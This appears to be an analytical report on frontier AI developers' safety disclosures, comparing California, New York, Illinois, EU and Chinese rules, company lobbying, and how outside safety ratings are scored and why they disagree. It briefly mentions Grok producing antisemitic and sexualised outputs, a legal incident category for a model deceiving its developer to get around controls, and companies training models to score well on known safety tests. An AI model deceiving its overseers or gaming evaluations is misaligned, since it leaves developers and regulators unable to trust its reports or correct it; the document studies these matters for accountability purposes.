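xAI has the weakest record of keeping the same kind of failure from recurring, which is the best test of a fix. In May 2025, after Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised stricter reviews and a team to monitor it around the clock. Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and explained that faulty instructions had been active for 16 hours. That was a long time given the round-the-clock monitoring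 it had promised. That December, Grok began undressing people in photographs, and this went on publicly for days before xAI restricted it.

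## What the law makes companies disclose, and how they responded to it

Google said nothing about Gemini's break-ins for about seven weeks, and California's new AI law probably didn't require it to disclose them. Until recently, companies in the United States largely decided for themselves what to publish about the dangers of their models. California changed this with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has had the power to enforce its own rules since August. These laws require companies to document more, but much of what they write goes only to officials.

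| Law | What the public can read | What goes only to the authorities | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026 | Safety framework; a transparency report on each new frontier model | Incident reports; summaries of the risk from internal use | None required |
| **New York's RAISE Act**, from January 2027 | Safety framework; transparency reports | Incident reports | None required |
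| **Illinois's SB 315**, enacted in 2026 | Safety framework | Incident reports | Annual audit from 2028 |
| **EU AI Act**, enforced since August 2026 | Summary of the training content | Technical documents; incident reports; safety frameworks and model reports under the code of practice | The EU's AI Office can test models itself |
| **China's rules**, since 2023 | List of registered services; labels on AI-made content | Safety assessments; reports of unlawful content | Officials review a service before registering it |

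### California's SB 53

The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). If 30,000 chips each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, they would reach that total in about 96 days. Companies rarely publish how many calculations they used, so outsiders often can't tell whether the law covers a particular model. The doubt is greatest for Amazon and Microsoft, whose own models have trailed the leaders'. The strictest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Every large technology company exceeds that amount.

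These developers have to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. By the time they release a new frontier model, they also have to publish a transparency report on it that includes summaries of their risk assessments. A model card that contains this information is enough.

It can be unclear whether a company met the deadline. Meta published its full report on Muse Spark 20 days after launch, but it had summarised its findings on launch day, which may be all the law requires. Google gave its Argon model to trusted cyber defenders before the model's safety report was public. Whether Google met the deadline depends on whether such a limited release counts as deployment, and on what else it had published by then.

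Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the California Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The Future of Life Institute lists the four kinds of event that count:

- someone steals or tampers with the weights, and this causes death or injury
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm (the law sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage)
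- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

The break-ins during security tests probably fit none of these. They caused no known injuries, and no one has reported that the models deceived their own developers when they attacked other organisations' systems. In *Trust but Verify*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law as a first step that produces evidence for later rules, but say California still has to make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. Some people who wrote or advised on the analysis now work for Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the reports.

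The public may never see the incident reports that companies have to file. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that these reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027, California will publish a yearly summary that combines the incidents and leaves out the companies' names. Large developers also have to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. California's officials may now know more than any other outsider about internal use, the stage of a model's life that companies disclose least.

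Companies can black out parts of the public documents to protect trade secrets or security. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and keep the full text for five years, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*.

The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Alphabet had more than $400 billion in revenue in 2025, or about $1 million every 80 seconds. A public finding that a company had lied about its safety work might hurt it more than the fine. But Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and has to rely on news reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's own suspicions.

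In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the company was complying with the law. The accusation would have been harder to make if the framework had been vaguer.

SB 53 also forbids companies to retaliate against some whistleblowers, who can sue if it happens. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed this group to employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on a product team who found an alarming test result might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mostly protects people who report illegal conduct.

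### Faster reports in New York and audits in Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definition of an incident as California but gives companies 72 hours to report one. The 72 hours start once a company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't extend the deadline by putting off its conclusion. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

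Illinois's law goes furthest because it requires an independent audit every year from 2028. Neither of the other states requires one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor could check whether Google, for example, had followed its own steps before accepting a risk. It is less clear that an auditor could object if the company had followed every step but still accepted too much risk.

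Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to an employee who makes a report, and give officers and directors a quarterly summary. At Meta, reports about the framework would otherwise go to the governance team and the two executives who approve releases, so this requirement could bring the board a complaint that might not have reached it. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

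### Europe and China

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then assess and reduce risks such as help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the public gets a summary of the content used for training, while technical documents go to the authorities or to companies that build on the model.

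A voluntary code of practice spells out the law's requirements in more detail. A developer that signs its safety chapter sends its framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office, and has to publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. The model report also has to explain how the company intends the model to behave, including which topics it should refuse and the standing instructions it receives. The Future of Life Institute found no such detailed public specification for Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.1. The AI Office may therefore know much more about Google and xAI than the public does.

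The code's deadlines for reporting incidents range from 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. It also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, so the Gemini break-ins were more likely to count as reportable in Europe than in California. Any report would still have gone to the AI Office, not the public.

The AI Office can demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, 3% would be about $12 billion. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained these powers. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, says the approach had been very cooperative until then. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

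Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that by October the European Commission was reviewing replies to its requests from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The article did not name the companies, and receiving a request is not evidence of a breach. Alibaba publishes model weights, but doing so does not exempt a developer from the rules on systemic risk. Models released before August 2025 have extra time to comply.

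China's rules mostly concern the content that AI models produce. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu must assess and register their public AI services, and the government publishes a list of registered services without their test results. Under rules from 2023, providers must remove unlawful content, adjust the model if necessary and report the matter to the authorities. They must also label AI-made content, under a binding standard that Alibaba helped to draft. The Future of Life Institute notes that this reporting system is not directly tied to catastrophic risks. A Chinese company can therefore comply fully without publishing anything about whether its model could help someone make a weapon, which may partly explain why Alibaba has published no such results.

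### Who signed the European code and the White House accord

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and both comparators signed all three chapters of the European code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists xAI as a signatory of the safety chapter only, so xAI has to show that it meets the transparency and copyright rules in some other way. Meta refused to sign. Apple, NVIDIA and the large Chinese companies are not on the list either.

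Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected companies that signed the code to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The American government accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign. According to UGGC Avocats' *A Look Back At The Controversial Publication* (2025), companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act, and the Commission has said it will examine them more closely.

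Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty, went far beyond the Act and would slow the development of frontier models in Europe. According to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI accepted that part of the code promotes safety but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules an overreach. Google signed but had reservations, including that the code might expose trade secrets.

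Meta avoids the code's specific deadlines and documents by refusing to sign it, but whether a company signed is weak evidence of how careful it is. xAI signed the safety chapter but reported far less about Grok 4.1 than Meta, which signed nothing, reported about Muse Spark.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026, split the companies differently. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA signed it. Microsoft and Amazon did not, though the White House may not have asked them to. The accord includes outside audits, so its signatories could in theory have auditors well before Illinois requires them, but a company that ignored the accord would pay no fine.

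### What SB 53 appears to have changed

Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all issued new versions of their frameworks in the first half of 2026. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks to approaching deadlines in the United States and Europe. The companies had other reasons to revise their texts, but several of the changes resemble the law closely:

| Company | Change in 2026 | Matching part of SB 53 |
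|---|---|---|
| Google | Added a description of its governance | Frameworks must describe internal governance |
| Meta | Promised authorities summaries of the risk from internal use | Regular summaries to the state |
| Microsoft | Promises to publish important changes within 30 days | The same deadline |
| xAI | Calls its policy a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework" | The law's own term is "frontier AI framework" |

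Amazon's framework appears to be unchanged since before the law passed. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and Amazon's framework sets no limits on internal use. If Amazon has trained a model above the law's threshold, it would need to cover internal use in another document.

The duty to justify changes has so far had less effect than it could have. The law was already in force when Meta dropped the words "Stop development" without mentioning the change in its announcement. The law doesn't say how detailed a justification has to be.

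xAI has also gone to court. In December 2025, it sued California over a separate law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the law would expose trade secrets and violate its freedom of speech.

### Lobbying and stated commitments

A company's position on a bill shows which obligations it is willing to accept from someone else. The Future of Life Institute collected these positions up to early June 2026, but not for Microsoft or Amazon:

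| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 | Federal rules in place of state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Google** | Trade group opposed it | Trade groups opposed it | Trade group opposed it | Wanted federal leadership |
| **Meta** | Soft support, or no public position | Trade groups opposed it | Trade group opposed it | In favour |
| **xAI** | No public position | No public position | No public position | No public position |
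| **Anthropic (comparator)** | Endorsed it | None listed | Endorsed it | Against in 2025, though it prefers a federal standard |
| **OpenAI (comparator)** | Soft support, or no public position | None listed | Endorsed it | In favour |

The double entries are there because the sources disagree. The institute found no public position from Meta or OpenAI on SB 53, but Shen and Lim say in *Landmark laws for AI transparency* that both companies signalled soft support.

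The gap between public statements about regulation and lobbying is widest at Google. DeepMind's Shane Legg has said that AI can and should be regulated, and Demis Hassabis has compared its risks to climate change. Yet trade groups that represent Google or have ties to it opposed all three state laws. These groups have many members, so Google may not have chosen every position they took. But it could have endorsed SB 315 in its own name, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

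Meta's public position also conflicts with that of a trade association it belongs to. Zuckerberg said in September 2026 that he supported independent evaluators. Four months earlier, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members also include Google, had opposed the only one of these laws that requires independent audits. Musk, by contrast, publicly supported SB 1047, a stricter California bill from 2024, but xAI has taken no position on the laws that followed.

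The best evidence on Amazon and Microsoft is older. The *Financial Times* reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta were urging the Senate to ban state regulation of AI for ten years. The Senate rejected the proposal by 99 votes to 1.

Meta has put the most money into state politics. *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections to help candidates friendly to the AI industry. Meta also spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, more than Alphabet, Amazon or Microsoft, but that figure covers lobbying on every issue from privacy to taxes. Musk gave more than $250 million to support Donald Trump and other Republicans that year, but nothing links that money to a particular AI bill.

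Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, co-founded an opposing group, Leading the Future, which has raised more than $125 million. OpenAI says it does not fund such groups directly.

Industry opposition seems to have changed the law. SB 1047, which required outside audits, passed the legislature in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after technology companies objected. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, left audits out of SB 53, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called "very light-touch" in its analysis. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying weakened SB 53 too.

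The companies mainly argue that every state could write different rules, which would cost money and slow innovation without making anyone safer. TechNet, a trade group that represents Google, also argued that SB 53's disclosures could reveal trade secrets or help attackers. Both disclosure concerns are reasonable, and the law partly addresses them by allowing redactions.

The argument about differing laws is weaker than it sounds for the three existing state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks, in Europe as well as in the states. A company that must report the same incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York can send both states one report within 72 hours. Illinois's audits are an extra cost, but a company needs only one auditor if no other state has incompatible requirements. The argument would be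 much stronger if twenty states each defined a frontier model or an incident differently.

Some people who are usually wary of regulation accept mandatory transparency. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

The federal government has taken the companies' side on state laws. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that discourages states from regulating AI and directs the Justice Department to challenge their laws in court. Wiener replied that it was "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing and tell the states to do the same, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He thinks SB 53 would make a good national standard. The law already lets California accept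 compliance with a federal rule that is at least about as strict.

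## How published ratings are made and why they disagree

Several outside groups have turned this kind of evidence into scores, and they disagree even about whether Google or Meta does better. They disagree mostly because they measure different things. One group grades a company's whole approach to safety, another grades only the text of its safety framework, and a third tests whether the company's models refuse harmful requests.

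### What each rating measures

| Rating | What it covers | Who scores | How the scores combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Safety Index**, July 2026 | Nine companies, 37 indicators | Seven outside experts | Average of six domain grades, with no fixed weights inside a domain |
| **SaferAI's study** | Twelve safety frameworks, 65 criteria | SaferAI's researchers | Fixed weights, in four dimensions that count equally |
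| **AI Lab Watch**, last updated September 2025 | Companies' safety practices | Zach Stein-Perlman | One overall percentage |
| **Foundation Model Transparency Index**, December 2025 | 13 companies, 100 indicators | University researchers | Points out of 100 |
| **Artificial Analysis Safety Index**, December 2026 | Models' answers to harmful and harmless requests | Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company | Weighted average in which refusals count more |

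The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the broadest of the published ratings. Its six domains are risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The current harms domain includes benchmark scores, user privacy, serious incidents and military use. The institute's staff collect public evidence and send each company a 35-question survey. Google DeepMind and Meta answered the latest survey, while xAI and Alibaba did not.

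SaferAI, a French nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, bases its ratings only on the companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) takes its criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria include whether a company states how much risk it will accept, whether it promises to look for dangers nobody has listed yet, and whether anyone independent can challenge its decisions. A framework gets 0% for a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. Companies get more credit for writing "we will" than "we may consider".

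The twelve frameworks scored between 8% and 34% against a deliberately demanding standard. A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion from its peers would still get only 54%. The same companies can score far higher against an easier standard, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows which standard was used. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Google DeepMind 75% and Meta 48% in its 2023 comparison with the British government's best practices, and Google scored 77% in the study of the White House commitments.

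SaferAI's researchers acknowledge a more serious limit of their method, which is that they check whether a framework describes a process but not whether the process is any good. A company could get a high mark for publishing a clear capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures disclosure in general, including disclosure about training data, the model itself and how people use it. IBM scored 95 out of 100, and xAI scored 14. This information is useful to customers and researchers, but a developer could get an excellent score by thoroughly documenting a dangerous model.

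Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the newest rating, which also differs from the others in what it measures. Its five sets of tests check whether models refuse harmful requests but still answer harmless ones on the same subjects, and one set checks whether the refusals survive common tricks. The company limited the first version to harms that almost everyone condemns and left out subjects such as manipulation and bias, where the right answer is a matter of judgement. A high score would be good evidence that a model is hard to misuse in simple ways, but almost no evidence about whether the developer could keep control of a more capable model.

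### How judgements become a score

The institute's reviewers give each company a letter grade in each domain they assess, though some reviewers don't assess all six. The institute turns the letters into numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, and averages them to get a domain score. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, which gives some indicators much more influence than others. Existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten. If reviewers weighted the indicators within a domain equally, each one would count for 1/24 of the overall score in existential safety and 1/60 in information sharing.

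Reviewers can ignore this arithmetic, because the institute lets them decide how much each indicator matters. They can therefore give a company much more credit for running a difficult test than for signing a vague pledge. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a low average reflects broad agreement or two very harsh reviewers.

SaferAI's calculation is much easier to follow. Its researchers publish the weight of every criterion, and a score and explanation for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. The weights are still a matter of judgement. Two researchers produced the first scores and two others checked them for consistency. Readers who disagree with a score can change it and recalculate the total.

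Artificial Analysis also had to choose how much weight to give refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would come first if only refusals counted. Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while another refuses 80% and answers 98%. The first model wins by 86.7 to 86.0 if refusals count twice as much, but the second wins by 89 to 82.5 if both measures count equally. A hospital and a software company might reasonably prefer different weights.

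### Which companies each rating covers

| | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI's study | Transparency Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Google** | 2.01 (C) | 20% | Covered |
| **Meta** | 1.32 (D+) | 21% | Covered |
| **Microsoft** | Not covered | 18% | Not covered |
| **Amazon** | Not covered | 18% | Covered |
| **xAI** | 0.65 (F) | 16% | 14 out of 100 |
| **Alibaba** | 0.87 (D-) | Not covered | 26 out of 100 |
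| **NVIDIA** | Not covered | 16% | Not covered |
| **Apple, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei, Tencent** | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| **Anthropic (comparator)** | 2.66 (C+) | 34% | Covered |
| **OpenAI (comparator)** | 2.28 (C) | 33% | Covered |

Google, Meta and xAI are the only large technology companies in all three ratings. The Future of Life Institute chose its nine companies mainly from the developers with the most capable models, using a public leaderboard from April 2026, and made sure to include North America, Europe and Asia. That rule is sensible for an index of frontier models, but it leaves out Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and NVIDIA. A company can therefore distribute other developers' models to a huge number of people without being graded.

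SaferAI chose companies that had published a framework after promising to do so at the Seoul summit. Alibaba and Apple had no framework to score. Absence from SaferAI's list is therefore a bad sign, whereas Microsoft's absence from the institute's index is not evidence of how careful the company is.

SaferAI's study is the only one of the three that covers Microsoft's and Amazon's management of severe risks in much detail. The study, by Stelling and colleagues, gave both companies 18% overall. Of the six large companies, Microsoft scored highest on safeguards (28%) and governance (25%) but lowest on identifying risks (7%), while Amazon's scores were more even. xAI got 22% for identifying risks, the same as Google, but only 5% for what it would do about them. Microsoft and xAI have since replaced the frameworks on which these scores were based.

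Ratings also treat open models very differently. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, filters included, but runs open-weight models on its own machines without separate safety filters, because a determined attacker could do the same. This is a realistic test of misuse, but a company that offers a well-protected service based on an open model gets no credit for the protection. Openness tends to help in Stanford's index, where the five developers with open weights scored better on average than the eight without them, although Alibaba and Meta were in the bottom half. Publishing a model's weights can therefore raise a company's score in one rating and lower it in another, and both results can be correct.

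### Google and Meta

The ratings disagree most clearly about Google and Meta. SaferAI rates Meta above Google, 21% to 20%, while the Future of Life Institute rates Google well above Meta, 2.01 to 1.32. AI Lab Watch also rated Google higher, 20% to 5%. Google's matching 20% scores from SaferAI and AI Lab Watch are a coincidence, because the two scales are unrelated.

The institute's domain grades show where Google's lead comes from. Each gap in the table uses the lowest number that earns the letter, so it is only approximate:

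| Domain | Google DeepMind | Meta | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---:|
| **Information sharing** | B- | D+ | 1.4 |
| **Current harms** | C | D- | 1.3 |
| **Risk assessment** | C+ | D+ | 1.0 |
| **Existential safety** | D | F | 1.0 |
| **Governance and accountability** | C- | D+ | 0.4 |
| **Safety frameworks** | C | C- | 0.3 |

Google and Meta are closest on safety frameworks, the only subject that SaferAI scores, which accounts for about 6% of the total gap between them. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave both companies a D+ for frameworks, but gave Google a B and Meta a D for information sharing. The institute's panel and SaferAI therefore roughly agree about the frameworks, but the panel also grades five other subjects, and Google does better on all of them.

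The gap between Google and Meta is widest on information sharing. Neither company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models or a detailed account of how they should behave, so Google's lead must come from the other eight indicators. One is whether a company has signed the European code of practice, which Google signed and Meta refused to sign. Others cover reports to the G7, plans for reporting serious incidents, and whether a company's leaders talk openly about extreme risks. Outsiders can learn something about safety from some of these indicators, but others mostly give companies credit for joining voluntary schemes.

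Meta's lead in SaferAI's study is tiny. The four dimensions are risk identification, risk analysis, safeguards and governance, in that order:

- Meta: (23 + 27 + 20 + 15) / 4 = 21.25
- Google: (22 + 21 + 27 + 12) / 4 = 20.5

If Google had scored 16% on governance instead of 12%, which is still below the median of 20%, its average would have been 21.5 and it would have come out ahead. With its actual scores, Google would lead by 21.2 to 21.1 if safeguards counted for a third of the total instead of a quarter and the other dimensions shared the rest equally.

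Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's result to clearer commitments on identifying how a model could cause a catastrophe and on monitoring models after release. Google relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". It also lost credit on governance for removing the names of its three internal councils from version 3.0 of its framework. Google may have kept the councils and changed nothing about how it works, but its score fell because the rating is based on the text.

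A single judgement can change a company's overall score by more than the final gap between two companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation*, a scoring sheet from July 2025, uses criteria that match SaferAI's. Meta scored 90% and Google 10% on whether a framework at least describes in words how much risk is acceptable. This criterion counts for about 2.3% of the total (a third of 80% of 35% of 25%), so the 80-point difference was worth nearly two points overall, more than twice Meta's lead in the later study.

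The scores also changed between that sheet and the study. In July 2025, Meta scored 33% for identifying risks and Google 17%, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025). In the study, they scored 23% and 22%. Google had published a new framework in the meantime. But Stelling and colleagues name only Google and xAI as having updated their frameworks during the analysis, so Meta's ten-point drop probably came from a stricter reading of much the same text. A one-point difference between two companies is too small to matter when a second reading can change a dimension's score by ten points.

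Both scores are also out of date. Google now uses version 3.1 of its framework, and Meta replaced its own in April 2026. SaferAI has continued to update its ratings, most recently in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

AI Lab Watch shows a much larger gap between Google and Meta because its founder also counted things such as published safety research and model reports, and Google had produced much more research than Meta. He last updated the site in September 2025, seven months before Meta published its new framework and its report on Muse Spark. Its 5% score for Meta is best read as describing the company before it changed course.

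These results are more compatible than the rankings suggest. Meta's written commitments were about as strong as Google's, or slightly stronger, while Google did more research and told outsiders more. The first result is useful for finding out what a company has promised, while the second deserves more weight when judging which company has shown more evidence of safety work.

### What a letter grade hides

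OpenAI's grade in the AI Safety Index fell from C+ to C between December 2025 and July 2026, although its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28. The institute gives each company the highest grade whose minimum score it reaches, and the minimum for a C+ is 2.3. One passage of the institute's report calls the 2.28 a C+, apparently by mistake, but the table below it gives a C, which is the grade Axios reported.

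A change that small could easily result from who was on the panel. If five reviewers graded all six domains and one of them lowered a company's grade by one step in one domain, such as from C+ to C, its overall score would fall by about 0.3 / (5 × 6) = 0.01. Three such decisions would explain OpenAI's lower grade. Google's score of 2.01 is barely above the 2.0 needed for a C, so two such decisions would have given it a C-.

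xAI's fall is a different matter. In December, the Future of Life Institute gave it 1.17, which was slightly better than Meta's 1.10. By July, xAI was down to 0.65 and Meta had risen to 1.32. It would take about fifty of those one-step decisions to move a company as far as xAI fell. Its grade went from a D to an F, skipping the D-, which is a harsher change than OpenAI's but doesn't begin to show that the drop was 17 times as large.

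The overall score can also hide large differences between categories. Alibaba Cloud averaged 0.87, with a C- for current harms, better than Meta's D-, and an F for risk assessment. Reviewers were pleasantly surprised by how well its models did on safety benchmarks but had almost no evidence about how it tests them for severe dangers.

### Comparing one year with another

As raters improve their methods, their ratings get better, but comparisons over time become less reliable. In SaferAI's first ratings, published in October 2024, xAI came last (Chow, 2024) and Google had twice Meta's score. By July 2025, Meta had overtaken Google, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), which says SaferAI had run "the same analysis" both times.

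SaferAI's 2024 ranking counted all of a company's public documents, including research papers and model reports. Its later ranking counted only safety frameworks, partly because the earlier method favoured companies that publish a lot. Google was among the companies with the most to lose from that change. Meta published its first framework between the two rankings, so some of its improvement was real, but the rankings can't show how much.

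Stanford's index has a similar problem. The average score fell by 17 points in 2025, and Meta's fell by 29. The researchers had changed the indicators for the first time that year and made several harder to satisfy, so a company could have disclosed as much as before and still lost points. Meta's fall still looks significant, because most of the other companies whose scores dropped lost fewer than ten points. Among the six companies scored every time, Meta ranked first in 2023 and near the bottom, below Google, in 2025.

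The Future of Life Institute has been more consistent, keeping 35 of its indicators from the December edition. It added a reviewer and two indicators under current harms, on serious incidents and military use. These changes might help to explain why xAI, whose chatbot had produced sexualised images of real people, did so badly. Another possible reason is that xAI, for the first time since the index began, did not answer the institute's survey. xAI's grade for information sharing fell from a C+ in July 2025 to a D a year later.

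### The raters' own positions

None of the raters is entirely neutral. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, and two of its indicators reflect its own activities. One gives companies credit for answering its survey. The other concerns a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company whose goal is superintelligence can hardly sign it. People who share the institute's view will think the lower mark is right, but others might see the indicator as a test of opinion.

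Several of the reviewers hold strong public views. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment for the Future of Life Institute. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. Strong views about a danger may still affect how harshly someone grades, even without a financial conflict, but the reviewers' grades are confidential, so readers can't check whether they did.

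The institute's funding gives less reason for concern. Its largest donor is Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, long before he founded xAI. xAI's grade of F does not suggest favouritism.

SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and gave it the third-highest score in the study, ahead of Google and Meta. Stelling and colleagues disclose this. The high score may have an innocent explanation, since a company that takes SaferAI's advice will naturally write the kind of document SaferAI likes. But the case also shows that a company can raise its score by learning what the raters look for, whether or not it changes how it builds its models.

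Artificial Analysis developed the list of risks behind its index with NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both make models. Scale AI, which Meta partly owns, was among the many other supporters. There are good reasons to involve companies, because they know a lot about how people misuse their models, but they also have an interest in which harms the index measures first. There is no sign that they influenced the scores, and the decision to test open models without filters is, if anything, inconvenient for NVIDIA, which publishes open models.

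Google DeepMind objected to SaferAI's 2025 ratings, saying that it was committed to developing AI safely and that the ratings did not take all of its safety work into account, Semafor reported. SaferAI had left some of that work out deliberately. Outsiders can hold a company to its framework but not to the rest of its safety work, so Google could answer the criticism most directly by writing more of that work into its framework.

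More often, companies respond by not taking part. In 2024, 74% of the companies that the Stanford researchers contacted agreed to submit a transparency report, but only 30% did in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM. The researchers had to collect the information on xAI, Alibaba and four other companies themselves, and they used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed. This may be slightly unfair to those companies, because a company knows best where it has published something, but they could have corrected that by filling in the report.

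The ratings also draw on one another, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. The Future of Life Institute takes its framework indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI, though its own reviewers assign the grades, and it built its count of safety research on AI Lab Watch's list. If SaferAI overlooked a passage in Meta's framework, the institute's reviewers might miss it too. A separate assessment by researchers at UC Berkeley in April 2026 compared Google and Meta with the two comparators and found that the four companies followed recommended practices to varying degrees, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, but it also left out Microsoft and Amazon.

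## Why safety practice is hard to judge from outside

Raters rely on what companies publish, their survey answers and how their public models behave. None of this directly shows how carefully a company tests a model, guards it or uses it internally. The Future of Life Institute concluded that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, stated commitments were an "unreliable proxy" for actual safety practice. There are at least seven reasons for the gap, and they need different remedies.

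### What gets in the way

The most basic obstacle is that companies choose what to disclose. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Contracts with outside testers are usually confidential, and the developer can influence when a test happens, what it covers and which results are published. A standard report would help because every company would face the same questions, and readers would notice any left unanswered.

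Some secrecy is justified. A full account of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon could itself help them, and a detailed description of a safeguard makes it easier to break. But a company with an embarrassing result can give the same reason for silence, and outsiders can't tell the two cases apart. One remedy is for a vetted outsider to read the secret material and publish only the conclusions. Another is to run tests in cryptographically secure environments, so that the company can keep its model secret and the tester can keep the questions secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot of this method.

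Legal risk discourages companies from making precise promises, because vague ones are harder to break. Stelling and colleagues note that California's law also leaves it unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework, which is another reason to prefer vague wording. They think today's frameworks are more useful for helping a company learn than for holding it to account. Lawmakers could make vague wording much less advantageous by specifying what every framework must contain. They could also reduce the penalty for a company that finds, reports and fixes its own breach.

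Companies that know how outsiders will measure them may raise their scores without improving their safety practice. The median framework in SaferAI's study scored 0% for having an executive risk officer, so a company could gain points just by giving an existing executive a new title. It could also train a model on tasks that resemble a well-known safety test. As a remedy, Brundage and colleagues suggest drawing on penetration testing, in which testers search creatively for weaknesses instead of working through a fixed list. This is harder to game, but it also makes companies harder to compare, because each tester looks in different places.

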